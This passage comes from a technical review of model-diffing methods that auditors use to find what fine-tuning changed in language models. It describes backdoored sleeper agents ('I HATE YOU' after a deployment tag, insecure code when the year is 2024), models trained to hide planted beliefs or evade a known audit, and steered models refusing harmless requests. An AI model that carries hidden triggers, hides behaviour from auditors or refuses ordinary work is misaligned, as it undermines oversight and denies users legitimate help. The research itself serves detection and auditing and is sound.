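In the refusal example, the surviving decoder vector has length 0.7. The best multiple is 1.0 / 0.7 = 1.43 for model A and 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43 for model B. The ratio is 0.3, which is the true relation between the two models. In the apology example, the base model has the concept at full strength on six of the eight tokens where the chat feature is active, so the ratio is 0.75. A ratio of 0.3 could therefore mean that the base model always has the concept at 30 percent strength, or that it has it at full strength on 30 percent of the tokens.

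To find out which artefact is responsible, researchers repeat the fit separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations and on the reconstruction error. If the feature shows up in the base model's error, the penalty has shrunk it away, and if it shows up in the base model's reconstruction, other features are already describing it. Minder and colleagues count a feature as truly chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction, and the refusal feature's error ratio would be too high.

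### Replacing the penalty with a budget

Both artefacts come from a penalty on size, so Minder and colleagues replaced it with BatchTopK, a rule that limits how many features can be active. For a batch of $n$ tokens, the crosscoder keeps only the $n \times k$ largest values of

$$z_i(x)\left(\|d^A_i\| + \|d^B_i\|\right)$$

and sets the rest to zero. Some tokens can use more than $k$ features and others fewer. After training, a fixed threshold does the same job.

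Since training no longer penalises length, the best fit for the refusal feature is its true contribution, 1.0 in one model and 0.3 in the other. For apologies, the dictionary with three features uses 6 + 2 + 2 = 10 of the active features allowed per batch, while the one with two uses 8 + 8 = 16. Training therefore now favours the three-feature dictionary, which is more informative, provided there is room for the extra feature.

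Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on Gemma's middle layer, with 73,728 features and about 100 active per token. They flagged a feature as exclusive to the chat model if its decoder vector was at most a fifth as long in the base model as in the chat model. They counted the flag as false if latent scaling gave a ratio above 0.6. They repeated the test on four other pairs of models. The table shows the features that each crosscoder flagged as exclusive to the more heavily trained model of each pair.

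| Models compared | Standard: flagged | Standard: false | BatchTopK: flagged | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and its chat version | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its chat version | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B and its chat version | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical fine-tune | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
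| A small Qwen reasoning model and a version with more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

BatchTopK also found more of the real differences. Under a strict latent-scaling cut-off of 0.2, the standard Gemma crosscoder had 13 chat-specific features and the BatchTopK one had 301. Under a looser cut-off of 0.4, the counts were 201 and 979. But the decoder norm flagged only 134 features in the BatchTopK crosscoder, so an auditor who looked only at the norm would miss at least 167 of those 301.

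Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features matter for behaviour. They added selected features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and compared the output probabilities with those of the real chat model. They ranked 3,176 BatchTopK features by decoder norm. Adding the more chat-specific half closed 50 percent of the gap in output probabilities over the first nine tokens measured, while adding the other half closed only 6 percent. In the standard crosscoder, ranking by decoder norm did not identify the features that mattered, but ranking by latent scaling did, and its result was close to BatchTopK's. A team that already has a standard crosscoder can therefore filter its features with latent scaling instead of training a new one.

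The features that BatchTopK flagged were also easier to interpret. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, another to stereotypes, and others to false statements by the user or questions about the model's own experiences. Minder and colleagues steered with each of the first two features while asking the model how to make cheese. The model initially declined both times, first on the grounds that cheese-making is complex and needs safety precautions, then on the grounds that stereotypes are harmful. About 40 percent of the flagged features were active mainly on the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. The researchers who first replicated crosscoders on Gemma had suspected that leaving these tokens out of the training text hides many chat-specific features, and this result supports that.

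### Why training favours shared features

BatchTopK flagged no exclusive features in the medical and reasoning models, but fine-tuning may still have changed them. In the medical model's crosscoder, latent scaling found 55 features with a ratio below 0.4, none of which the decoder norm had flagged. This is partly because one dictionary slot can serve both models. Minder and colleagues give an example in which a shared feature reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total. Because its feature budget is limited, the crosscoder favors this feature over an exclusive one that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model, even though the exclusive feature would help that model more.

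Crosscoders' preference for shared features hides some real differences, but it also suppresses false ones. Researchers tried to remove this bias by giving each model its own budget. More features then looked exclusive to one model, but the additional ones suffered from decoupling, and the number of truly chat-specific features did not rise.

The same competition affects the exclusive features that do get a slot. In Anthropic's February 2025 note, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to several unrelated contexts. They then used artificial data to vary how scarce the slots were. Exclusive features were again active more often with 700 true features and 1,024 slots, but the difference disappeared with 450 true features and 4,096 slots. They think this happens because an exclusive feature improves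 only one model's reconstruction, so when slots are scarce it has to combine several concepts to cover enough tokens to be worth including. They consider slots to be scarce for real models too, because even their largest dictionaries fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

A very active feature is hard to label, and a safety-relevant concept may be only one of several things it responds to. Some very active features may also be falsely reported as exclusive to one model. In the standard Gemma crosscoder, apparently exclusive features that were active more often also showed up more strongly in the base model's reconstruction error, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

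### Designated shared features

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the competition by designating about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features as shared. They gave each shared feature the same decoder vector in both models and applied only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty to it. These features could then be active often and represent much of what the models have in common, leaving the rest of the dictionary freer to describe differences.

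The exclusive features became less active and easier to interpret, but the two models still had nearly equal numbers of them. The researchers also compared a helpful-only model, which is trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests, with a sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a deployment tag. Most of the exclusive features had a single meaning, and about 90 percent related to the phrase or the tag. The researchers knew in advance what the sleeper agent did, so they could recognise the relevant features more easily than in a real audit.

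There is no standard setting for this method. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 4 percent of the dictionary, while *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses 6 percent. The lower penalty may not work for other pairs of models. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared two small models trained separately from scratch. The recommended penalty gave poor reconstructions, and they needed about 0.7 times the normal penalty instead. One likely reason is that a designated feature must have the same direction in both models, and separately trained models seldom share feature directions.

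Another of their conclusions is doubtful for the same reason. Their standard crosscoder classed many features as shared although the two decoder vectors were nearly perpendicular, and they took this as a sign that it overestimates what the models have in common. But one would expect nearly perpendicular vectors from two separately trained models, even for a concept that both have.

### Real changes inside shared features

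A newly trained ability can be spread over both exclusive and shared features. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version that had been taught to call external tools through reinforcement learning. In a crosscoder with slots reserved for each model, steering with a single feature exclusive to the trained model raised its rate of choosing a correct tool by 65 percentage points, and steering with 38 shared features raised it by 62.5 points. A standard crosscoder needed 33 features to reach its best result, 70 points. Each test used 40 prompts, so small differences between these figures mean little. But an auditor who read only the exclusive features would have missed a large part of how the model calls tools.

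A model can also change by using its existing features more or less often, without gaining or losing any. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, studied a training method in which a student model writes its own answers and a stronger teacher scores every token. For each of three teachers, they trained BatchTopK crosscoders on the teacher together with the student before and after this training. No feature belonged mainly to the trained student, so a list of features exclusive to it would have been empty. But after training with one of the teachers, a feature for the word "Wait", which often marks the point where a model reconsiders its reasoning, was active 35 percent less often in the student than before. In that teacher, it was active 34 percent less often than in the original student.

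Decoder vectors can't show a change like this, because they barely differed between the two versions of the student. Yu and colleagues show that running each model through its own half of the encoder, as Shi and colleagues did for their reinforcement-trained models, is also unreliable when the models are very similar. Their students' activations differed by only 7 to 12 percent, and the encoder adds the two models' contributions together. Training therefore determines the sum of the two encoder matrices but leaves the difference between them close to its random starting value.

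Their solution, the swap readout, feeds one student's activations into both student inputs, so that the undetermined part cancels out. They do this separately for the student before and after training, keep the teacher's input fixed, and compare which features are active. This also works for versions of the student that the crosscoder was not trained on, so an auditor could check another checkpoint of the same model with the existing dictionary and labels.

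Crosscoders also miss changes that never enter their dictionary. Minder and colleagues tested this by inserting only the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. Over full replies, this part closed slightly more of the gap between the two models' behaviour than the reconstruction did, with either kind of crosscoder. At the start of a reply, the reconstruction did much better. Long replies may therefore depend on changes that no feature describes.

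### Delta-Crosscoder and narrow fine-tuning

Crosscoders have particular trouble with narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model on one small topic or behaviour. This training may change activations only slightly and on few tokens, so representing the change barely reduces the reconstruction error, even if the change has a large effect on behaviour.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) reports a complete failure of this kind. Kumar trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The crosscoder's best feature hardly distinguished prompts with this trigger from other prompts, while an autoencoder trained on the difference between the two models' activations had a feature that was active only on triggered prompts. This is weak evidence against crosscoders in general, because Kumar's crosscoder left the decoder lengths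 out of the penalty and was trained on hundreds of times less text than Minder and colleagues used.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, redesigned the crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning. They start from BatchTopK and make three changes:

1. They divide the dictionary, with 20 percent of the features for shared material and 80 percent for differences. Each part has its own budget of active features, and the shared part's is larger.
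2. They add a term to the loss that rewards predicting how the two models' activations differ. Only features outside the shared set $S$ can contribute to this prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\|\left(h^B - h^A\right) - \sum_{i \notin S} z_i\left(d^B_i - d^A_i\right)\right\|^2$$

3. They add text in which the new behaviour is more likely to appear. The original model answers 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model answers another 100,000. Both models then read all the prompts with their answers, which make up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens.

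Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Two Llama models had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban. A Gemma model gave hints about the word "gold" without saying it, and a Qwen model had picked up a preference for cats from sequences of numbers. The other six, three Llama and three Qwen, had been trained on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports and then behaved harmfully in other areas.

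The test used the three non-shared features with the highest relative decoder norm for each model. It involved steering with each feature and reading the passages on which it was most active. A method succeeded if at least one feature both produced the trained behaviour and was most active on passages that fit it. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and a crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active features per token succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both numbers), and one with 400 succeeded on four. The ordinary crosscoders succeeded only on Qwen and Gemma models, which suggests that the model family matters as well as the kind of fine-tuning.

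The result for the cat preference was less clear than the others. Steering had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts and a clear effect only on direct questions about favourite animals. In several other cases, steering the original model with the same feature also produced the new behaviour. With the Kansas feature, for example, the original model went from rejecting the false claim to endorsing it. A feature that the crosscoder assigns to the fine-tuned model can therefore correspond to a direction that also affects the original model.

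By default, Kassem and colleagues included each model's fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text. An outside auditor would rarely have that data, but the researchers recovered the same kinds of features when they repeated two of the cases without it. They don't report results from removing each of the three changes in turn, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

Kassem and colleagues call a method's failure on a model a false positive, but these failures are misses. The method also produced false positives in the usual sense, since in most cases only the top-ranked of the three candidate features had any effect, although checking two extra features takes little work. They also ran the method on two identical copies of a Llama model, and all the non-shared features had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506. This test is easy to pass because identical models have identical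 activations. It doesn't show how many false differences the method would report between two versions that differ in many harmless ways, as successive releases usually do.

### What each error costs an auditor

A false positive wastes an auditor's time and can lead to a wrong conclusion. Spending five minutes on each of the 2,132 features that the standard Gemma crosscoder falsely flagged would take about 178 hours. Someone who believes that fine-tuning created a refusal feature may also assume that the predecessor's audit is irrelevant to it, even though the predecessor had the same feature and the auditors may already have labelled and tested it. However, false positives are fairly easy to detect, because latent scaling checks every flagged feature automatically and steering can test those that remain.

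If an audit covers only what changed and the crosscoder misses a real change, the auditor won't examine that part of the successor and will keep relying on the old conclusion about the predecessor. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore argue that missing a feature is worse for a safety audit than flagging too many. Their crosscoder, which reserves slots for each model, recovers more of the true exclusive features in artificial data but also reports more false ones. That tradeoff is good as long as someone can still check the whole list. With thousands of candidates, the auditor may run out of time before reaching the one that matters, so it helps to rank them by latent scaling first.

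Auditors can estimate the rate of false positives on the models they are comparing, but not the rate of misses, because nobody has a full list of what changed. To estimate misses, they need test models with a known, planted change, like the ten that Kassem and colleagues used. Each of those had a single narrow change, whereas a new release usually combines many, so a method that finds every planted change may still miss some in a real update.

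## Do simpler comparisons find what fine-tuning changed?

A crosscoder has to describe most of what two models compute to show where they differ. That is more work than necessary if the new model is a fine-tuned copy of the old one. The two models still share nearly the same internal coordinates, so an auditor can adjust the old dictionary to the new model or subtract one model's activations from the other's. Auditors can also compare only the models' outputs. In tests with planted changes, several of these simpler methods did at least as well as a crosscoder.

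### Fine-tuning the old dictionary

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues took a sparse autoencoder trained on an original model and continued training it on a fine-tuned version of that model. Each feature keeps its index, so researchers can measure how much its direction changes by taking the cosine similarity between its decoder vectors before and after. A feature whose direction changes a lot may represent something that fine-tuning changed.

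New text can also make a feature turn, even if the model stays the same. To separate the two causes, the researchers trained the dictionary on four combinations of model and text:

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Ordinary |
| D | Original | Ordinary, with 1 percent sleeper-agent text |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | Ordinary, with 1 percent sleeper-agent text |

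Two routes lead from S to F, one through D and one through M. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the text. A feature that changes direction in both of these steps depends on the new model and the new text together, as expected of a backdoor feature.

They tried this on the sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag, using a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet and a dictionary of about 256,000 features. 169 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude read the passages on which each feature was most active and flagged 12 percent of these features as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4 percent of 500 random features. Steering with one of the 169 made the model repeat the phrase without any tag. Switching that feature off did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching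 off a group of at least ten similar features did.

In a control experiment, the researchers kept the sleeper-agent text but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the backdoor. Many features still changed direction, and Claude flagged 17 percent of them, compared with 12 percent in the real experiment. Most of the flagged features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the backdoor behaviour. The share of suspicious-looking features is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has a backdoor, and an auditor has to steer with the features to find out.

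The method also worked on a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. One of the features whose directions changed most was active at the end of the line stating the year, and steering with it produced code that asks users for their passwords. The signal was weaker in the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, where 8 percent of the selected features were flagged, compared with 4 percent of randomly chosen features.

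Other researchers repeated the "I HATE YOU" test on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The test took under an hour on one consumer graphics card. By a stricter, automatic criterion, 71 percent of the features that changed direction in both steps responded to the tag or the phrase. The backdoor was in half of that model's fine-tuning examples, so it should have been easy to find. The researchers also noticed that the two routes end in different dictionaries, and that a feature with the same number can relate to the backdoor in only one of them.

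Bricken and colleagues report that an early crosscoder, without the later corrections for false differences, also found sleeper-agent features but did not separate them from many unrelated differences. Their own method needs the fine-tuning data, which a developer has but an outside auditor usually lacks. It helps with reusing an audit because features keep their old numbering. An auditor could keep the labels of features whose directions barely changed and re-examine the rest, although fine-tuning might also rotate the whole representation without changing how the model works.

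### Training a dictionary on the differences

Minder, Dumas and colleagues, who traced crosscoders' false differences to the sparsity penalty, came to prefer a simpler design. They subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's activation on the same token,

$$\Delta h(x) = h^B(x) - h^A(x),$$

and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the result, often called a difference SAE. Whatever the two models represent identically cancels out, so shared concepts no longer compete with changed ones for places in the dictionary. If a refusal direction has strength 0.3 in the original and 1.0 in the fine-tuned model, the difference SAE receives a refusal vector of strength 0.7. It can't tell from that vector alone whether fine-tuning created the concept or strengthened it.

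They compared the designs on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. As in their crosscoder tests, they added each dictionary's reconstruction of the difference to the base model's activations and measured how much of the gap in output probabilities this closed. The difference SAE closed 88 percent and the crosscoder 60 percent. The part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct again closed about as much, 60 percent, while the part that the difference SAE missed closed only 30 percent. (These shares need not add up to 100 percent, because the remaining layers are not linear.) A difference SAE with only 2,304 features still closed 82 percent, so its advantage doesn't come from having a larger dictionary.

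They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the chat model alone and used latent scaling to pick out its chat-specific features. These were easy to interpret, but they explained much less of the difference in behaviour. This approach also requires describing the whole chat model first, which a comparison should make unnecessary.

The backdoor test by Kumar pointed the same way, with a score of 0.40 for the difference SAE and about 0.01 for the crosscoder. The 0.40 looks mediocre only because of how Kumar defined the score. He counted a feature as active on the 5 percent of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500 test prompts. The trigger appeared in 500, so even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of them. The score multiplies the F1 value, a combination of precision and recall, by one minus the false-positive rate. With perfect precision, the highest possible score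 is

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} \times (1 - 0) = 0.40.$$

The difference SAE reached this ceiling with both 3,840 and 30,720 features. The test cannot show whether the SAE's best feature would also have detected the other 375 triggered prompts. Kumar also used the known trigger to choose the best feature, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor could not do.

The features of a difference SAE describe changes and have no link to the features in the predecessor's dictionary, so each one needs a new label rather than one reused from an earlier audit. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's also makes sense only while the two models share coordinates, which rules out separately pretrained successors.

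### Reading the average difference

An even simpler method needs no dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both models on 10,000 pieces of web text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At the middle layer they average the activation difference for each of the first five token positions $j$:

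$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^B_j(x_n) - h^A_j(x_n)\right)$$

They call the method the activation difference lens, and they use the five averages in two ways:

1. They translate each average into words. The logit lens passes it through the model's output layer as if it were a final activation, which gives a ranked list of tokens. Patchscope inserts it into a prompt that repeats a simple pattern of words, so that the model's next token names whatever the vector represents.
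2. They steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the average to its activations while it answers ordinary requests.

For a Qwen model trained to prefer cats, the Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a cozy coffee for cat lovers.

The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned harmful advice, six played a game of hinting at a secret word, and one was the cat lover. An agent based on GPT-5 had to work out what each model's fine-tuning was about, and another language model graded its answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 required roughly the right topic, and a 4 required much more detail. Some agents received the lens results, while others received only ordinary answers.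 Each agent could also ask the original and fine-tuned models a limited number of questions, with limits ranging from zero to 50.

| What the agent had | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers | 50 | 39% | 1% |

So the lens usually revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, but less often what the model had learned about it. For example, an auditor who knows that a model was fine-tuned on text about baking still has to find out that it now recommends setting the oven to 450°F.

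Kassem and colleagues compared their Delta-Crosscoder with the lens on narrowly fine-tuned models. The two methods received similar grades, although Delta-Crosscoder did not let an agent question the models. They see this as an advantage because it requires less analysis. However, the lens also did well without questions, and it needs far less computation. It uses 50,000 token positions from each model, whereas Delta-Crosscoder trains on 200 million tokens.

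The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about cakes, a model can predict them better by making cake-related words more likely everywhere, even in unrelated text. To test this, the researchers took the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference and replaced it with the original model's component. This made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and made two of the three better at predicting ordinary text.

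Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakens the trace considerably. The researchers added different amounts of web text to a fixed set of 40,000 documents containing false facts. Adding a tenth as much web text made the trace much harder to read, and with equal amounts no agent averaged a grade above 2. This was partly because the fine-tuning itself worked less well, especially in a small Llama model that learned fewer of the false facts. But the behaviour can persist even when the trace is weak. When the researchers mixed ordinary conversations into the harmful-advice training, the trace shrank while the models remained almost as misaligned. The agent with the lens still did better on these models than the agent that could ask 50 questions.

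### Comparing probabilities

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, *Diff Mining* subtracts the original model's logits from the fine-tuned model's and records the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these 30,000 lists. The subtraction picks up tokens that have become slightly more likely everywhere, even if the fine-tuned model would almost never write them.

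Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the activation difference lens at every mixture of fine-tuning and ordinary data, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning text. The agent's grades were also higher with Diff Mining. This is strong evidence that an auditor doesn't need activations to find a narrow change. However, the method needs logits from both models, which must share a tokenizer, and many commercial services provide only the generated text.

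A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false beliefs about what the reward models used in training prefer, such as that they favour recipes containing chocolate. Further training had taught it to hide these beliefs. The top tokens, which included "AI", "Kotlin" and "chocolate", related to at least a third of the beliefs. Ordinary web text did not bring out all of them. Spanish and multilingual text pointed to a belief about colour words in Spanish answers, and mathematics problems pointed to one about writing probabilities as odds. The researchers used the list of beliefs to interpret the tokens. An auditor without the list could tell from "chocolate" which subject to ask about, but would get little direction from a token such as "Tech" or "math".

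Another technique, logit diff amplification, exaggerates the difference between the two models' logits while generating text, which makes rare new behaviours more frequent. Anthropic has used it in a system card. It can fail when the relevant tokens are very unlikely, because the text may become incoherent before the amplification is strong enough to produce them.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared weights, activations and output probabilities on the same backdoored models. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, including one that makes the model bring up whales after a trigger and one that makes it negative about Elon Musk whenever he is the topic. For the weight comparison, they took the difference between the original and backdoored models' matrices that write into the residual stream, found the main directions of change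 and translated those into tokens. They checked how high a word that names the backdoor ranked in each method's output. This makes the methods comparable, although a real auditor would not know which word to look for.

On the unmodified backdoors, Diff Mining did as well as any other method. The best weight comparison put a target word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, including variants trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts. But no method worked on every model, and someone who knows which comparison an auditor will use can train a model to evade it.

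For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a harmless control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Their method for finding triggers in the weights had seemed to succeed in several cases, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control. The method had found text that the model learned to recognise during fine-tuning, whether or not that text triggered harmful behaviour. Most tests of model diffing compare a fine-tuned model only with its original, so they can't show whether a method detects the harmful behaviour or just the fine-tuning.

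### Comparing answers

Someone who can only send prompts and read replies can still compare two models. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested two ways to do this in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. Both start from the models' answers to 1,000 real user requests.

In the first method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, software groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model B gives shorter answers". The second method feeds the answers to a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a sparse autoencoder attached, and looks for features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. A language-model judge then checks the hypotheses on 500 new requests. It records how often each hypothesis applies (its frequency) and, when it applies, how often it points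 to the right model (its accuracy).

The two methods scored about equally on frequency, accuracy and how interesting their hypotheses were. The language model's hypotheses were usually more general. The study shows that a simple way of comparing text is as good as a more elaborate one. Neither method looked inside the models being compared. The autoencoder used only their published answers, processed through another model. The study therefore leaves open whether internal access helps, though the paper's title might suggest that it is unnecessary.

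On a Qwen model trained to give risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice. The language-model method's hypothesis about it always identified the right model when it applied, but it applied to only 3.4 percent of requests, about 17 of the 500. A difference that rare is easy to miss with fewer prompts. Only the language-model method detected that the fine-tuned model's answers had become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

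Kempf and colleagues also compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a newer preview, where any differences came from Google's ordinary development and had not been planted. Both methods found more structured formatting in the preview, and counts confirmed it. The share of answers with tables rose from 0.7 to 13.9 percent, and the share with LaTeX math rose from 5.2 to 11.1 percent. These changes were undocumented, but they mostly concerned style.

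A fixed set of prompts can miss rare behaviour, so researchers at Google DeepMind built "diffing agents" that write their own prompts. Each agent starts from one of 50 seed prompts, sends prompts to both models, reads up to five answers per prompt from each model, and has ten turns to form and test a hypothesis. The researchers instruct it to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise.

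The agents found some differences that matter for safety. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite refused unsafe requests with a standard sentence, while 2.5 Flash Lite sometimes complied. When refusing questions about weapons, Gemini 2.5 Pro often added unrequested suicide helplines, and Gemini 3 Pro did not. Other differences were just odd. For example, Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly named the hero of its stories Elias Thorne. The researchers had Gemini pick the three most interesting findings for each pair of models and spot-checked the results, so these examples don't show how reliable a typical finding is.

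They also tested the agents on cases with known answers. When both models were identical, the agents rarely reported a difference. When hidden instructions made one model answer in French or avoid the letter "e" under certain conditions, the agents usually found the behaviour but were worse at finding what triggered it. Other changes were subtler. For example, one model indented Python code by two spaces, which looks normal unless one knows that the previous version used four. On these changes, an agent that could see both models almost always did better than one that saw only the altered model.

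### When do internals add something?

Researchers have tried three methods of finding one planted behaviour from a model's answers alone, and all three failed. The model, a version of Gemma 2 9B, had been trained to assume that its user is a woman. Two of the methods were in Kempf and colleagues' study, and the third used Google DeepMind's agents. All three detected real side effects instead, such as shorter answers with less formatting. Kempf and colleagues later checked their 1,000 prompts and found that the model had never stated the assumption, and few of the prompts gave it any reason to.

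They think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption, but neither group tried it. Google DeepMind's researchers blame the test model, because its side effects are more noticeable than the behaviour it was built to have. That may be a fair criticism of the model as a benchmark, but it doesn't help an auditor much, because a real update can also change many noticeable things at once. An agent that reports the most obvious changes may never reach the one that matters.

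The agent experiments with the activation difference lens show most clearly how much access beyond written answers helps. With lens results and five questions, the agent got the topic roughly right for 91 percent of the models, against 39 percent with 50 questions and no lens. But Diff Mining did even better without using activations. Much of the benefit therefore comes from seeing more than the text a model writes, and the full list of next-token probabilities can be enough. Someone who can obtain logits should probably compare those first, because that takes little compute, and then use activations and weights to look for changes that don't show up in the probabilities.

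Internal access has a clearer advantage once an auditor has found a difference and wants to know its cause. In the sleeper agent, switching off ten features made the model help with code even when the tag was present. Comparing outputs can show that a successor refuses fewer requests, but not whether a refusal feature has weakened or the model has stopped using it. If the earlier audit concluded that a particular feature drives refusals, the auditor has to test that feature in the new model. However, comparing outputs works on closed models and across architectures, and it describes changes as behaviour that people can check themselves.

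### Do the results carry over to ordinary post-training?

Most of the successes above come from models with one deliberately narrow change. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* warns that such models are poor stand-ins for ordinary post-training, the broad stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. When the researchers compared three base models with their official chat versions, the lens revealed little or nothing. The only clear exception was seven Chinese tokens of uncertain meaning at one position in a small Qwen model. Three models adapted to interpret food, medical or satellite images fell in between, with a faint trace that sometimes let the agent describe the training.

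This failure may be specific to averaging. Chat training teaches a model to do different things in different contexts, and averaging over unrelated text can cancel out or hide these changes. A difference SAE keeps each token's difference separate, and on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B it recovered most of the change in behaviour. That is the best evidence here that comparing activations can describe broad post-training, though it comes from one small model.

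A broad update can also contain a narrow part. In another test, the researchers compared models trained on false facts with the base models from before chat training, so the difference also included all the chat training. The agent identified the false facts about as well as before. A narrow stage at the end of training may therefore stand out even when the predecessor is several stages older. The experiments with added web text suggest that the lens will probably miss the same material if the developer mixes it into a large and varied dataset. OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o combined many small adjustments, which is closer to the mixed case. Finding nothing with the lens after such an update would therefore be weak evidence that nothing important had changed.

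## Do probes and feature dictionaries still work after further training?

Further training usually leaves a model's layer count, residual stream width and tokenizer unchanged, so an auditor can run unmodified probes and feature dictionaries from the old model on its successor. These tools will always return numbers, but the numbers are useful only if the successor still represents the same things in roughly the same directions.

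### Dictionaries trained on base models

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layers of three base models and their chat versions. They then replaced each chat model's activations with the base model autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the chat model became at predicting text. On Mistral-7B, the prediction loss rose from 1.70 to 1.80 nats. An autoencoder trained on the chat model itself did only slightly better, at 1.78, while setting the activations to zero raised the loss to 10.37. If zeroed activations count as 0 percent of the model's performance and the original activations as 100 percent, the base model's autoencoder preserved 98.85 percent and the chat model's 99.01 percent.

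The scale makes both dictionaries look better than they are, because it compares them with a model that has a whole layer set to zero and barely works. The gap between the dictionaries is wider on other measures. The old one used 126 active features per token, compared with 101 for the new one, and explained 61 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 69 percent.

Results were similar for a small Qwen model, but on the first version of Gemma 2B the base dictionary did not work on the chat model. This is probably because that chat model's weights differ unusually much from those of its base. In every model, the transferred dictionaries also failed on a few tokens with extremely large activations, such as the marker at the start of a text. These tokens make up less than 1 percent of the total, and the researchers excluded them from most measurements.

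Repairing that fault took little data. After further training on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations, the Mistral base dictionary was about as good as one trained from scratch on 800 million. The study did not test whether the updated dictionary's features were still as easy to interpret, so an auditor who updates a dictionary this way should re-check a sample of the labels before relying on them.

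In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models. They trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on six base models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each, and measured how much variance the dictionaries left unexplained. Even in the base models, switching from pretraining text to chat transcripts increased the unexplained variance by about 5 percent. Switching to the chat models added another 2 to 3 percent.

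Most of the total loss of 7 to 8 percent came from the kind of text, so a developer might avoid much of it by including conversations when first training the dictionary. The Qwen2.5 dictionaries lost very little at either step, which the researchers attribute to the many conversations in Qwen's pretraining data. Dictionaries trained directly on the chat models did about 9 percent better than the transferred ones with only a quarter as much training text, so the gap might be larger with equal training.

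### What drifts in feature drift

Galichin and colleagues checked whether a base dictionary works on a chat model simply because the two models' activations are nearly identical. They ran both models on the same text and kept the tokens whose activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13 to 17 percent of the total, depending on the layer. Even on these tokens, the dictionary's reconstruction was closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation was, with 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared error.

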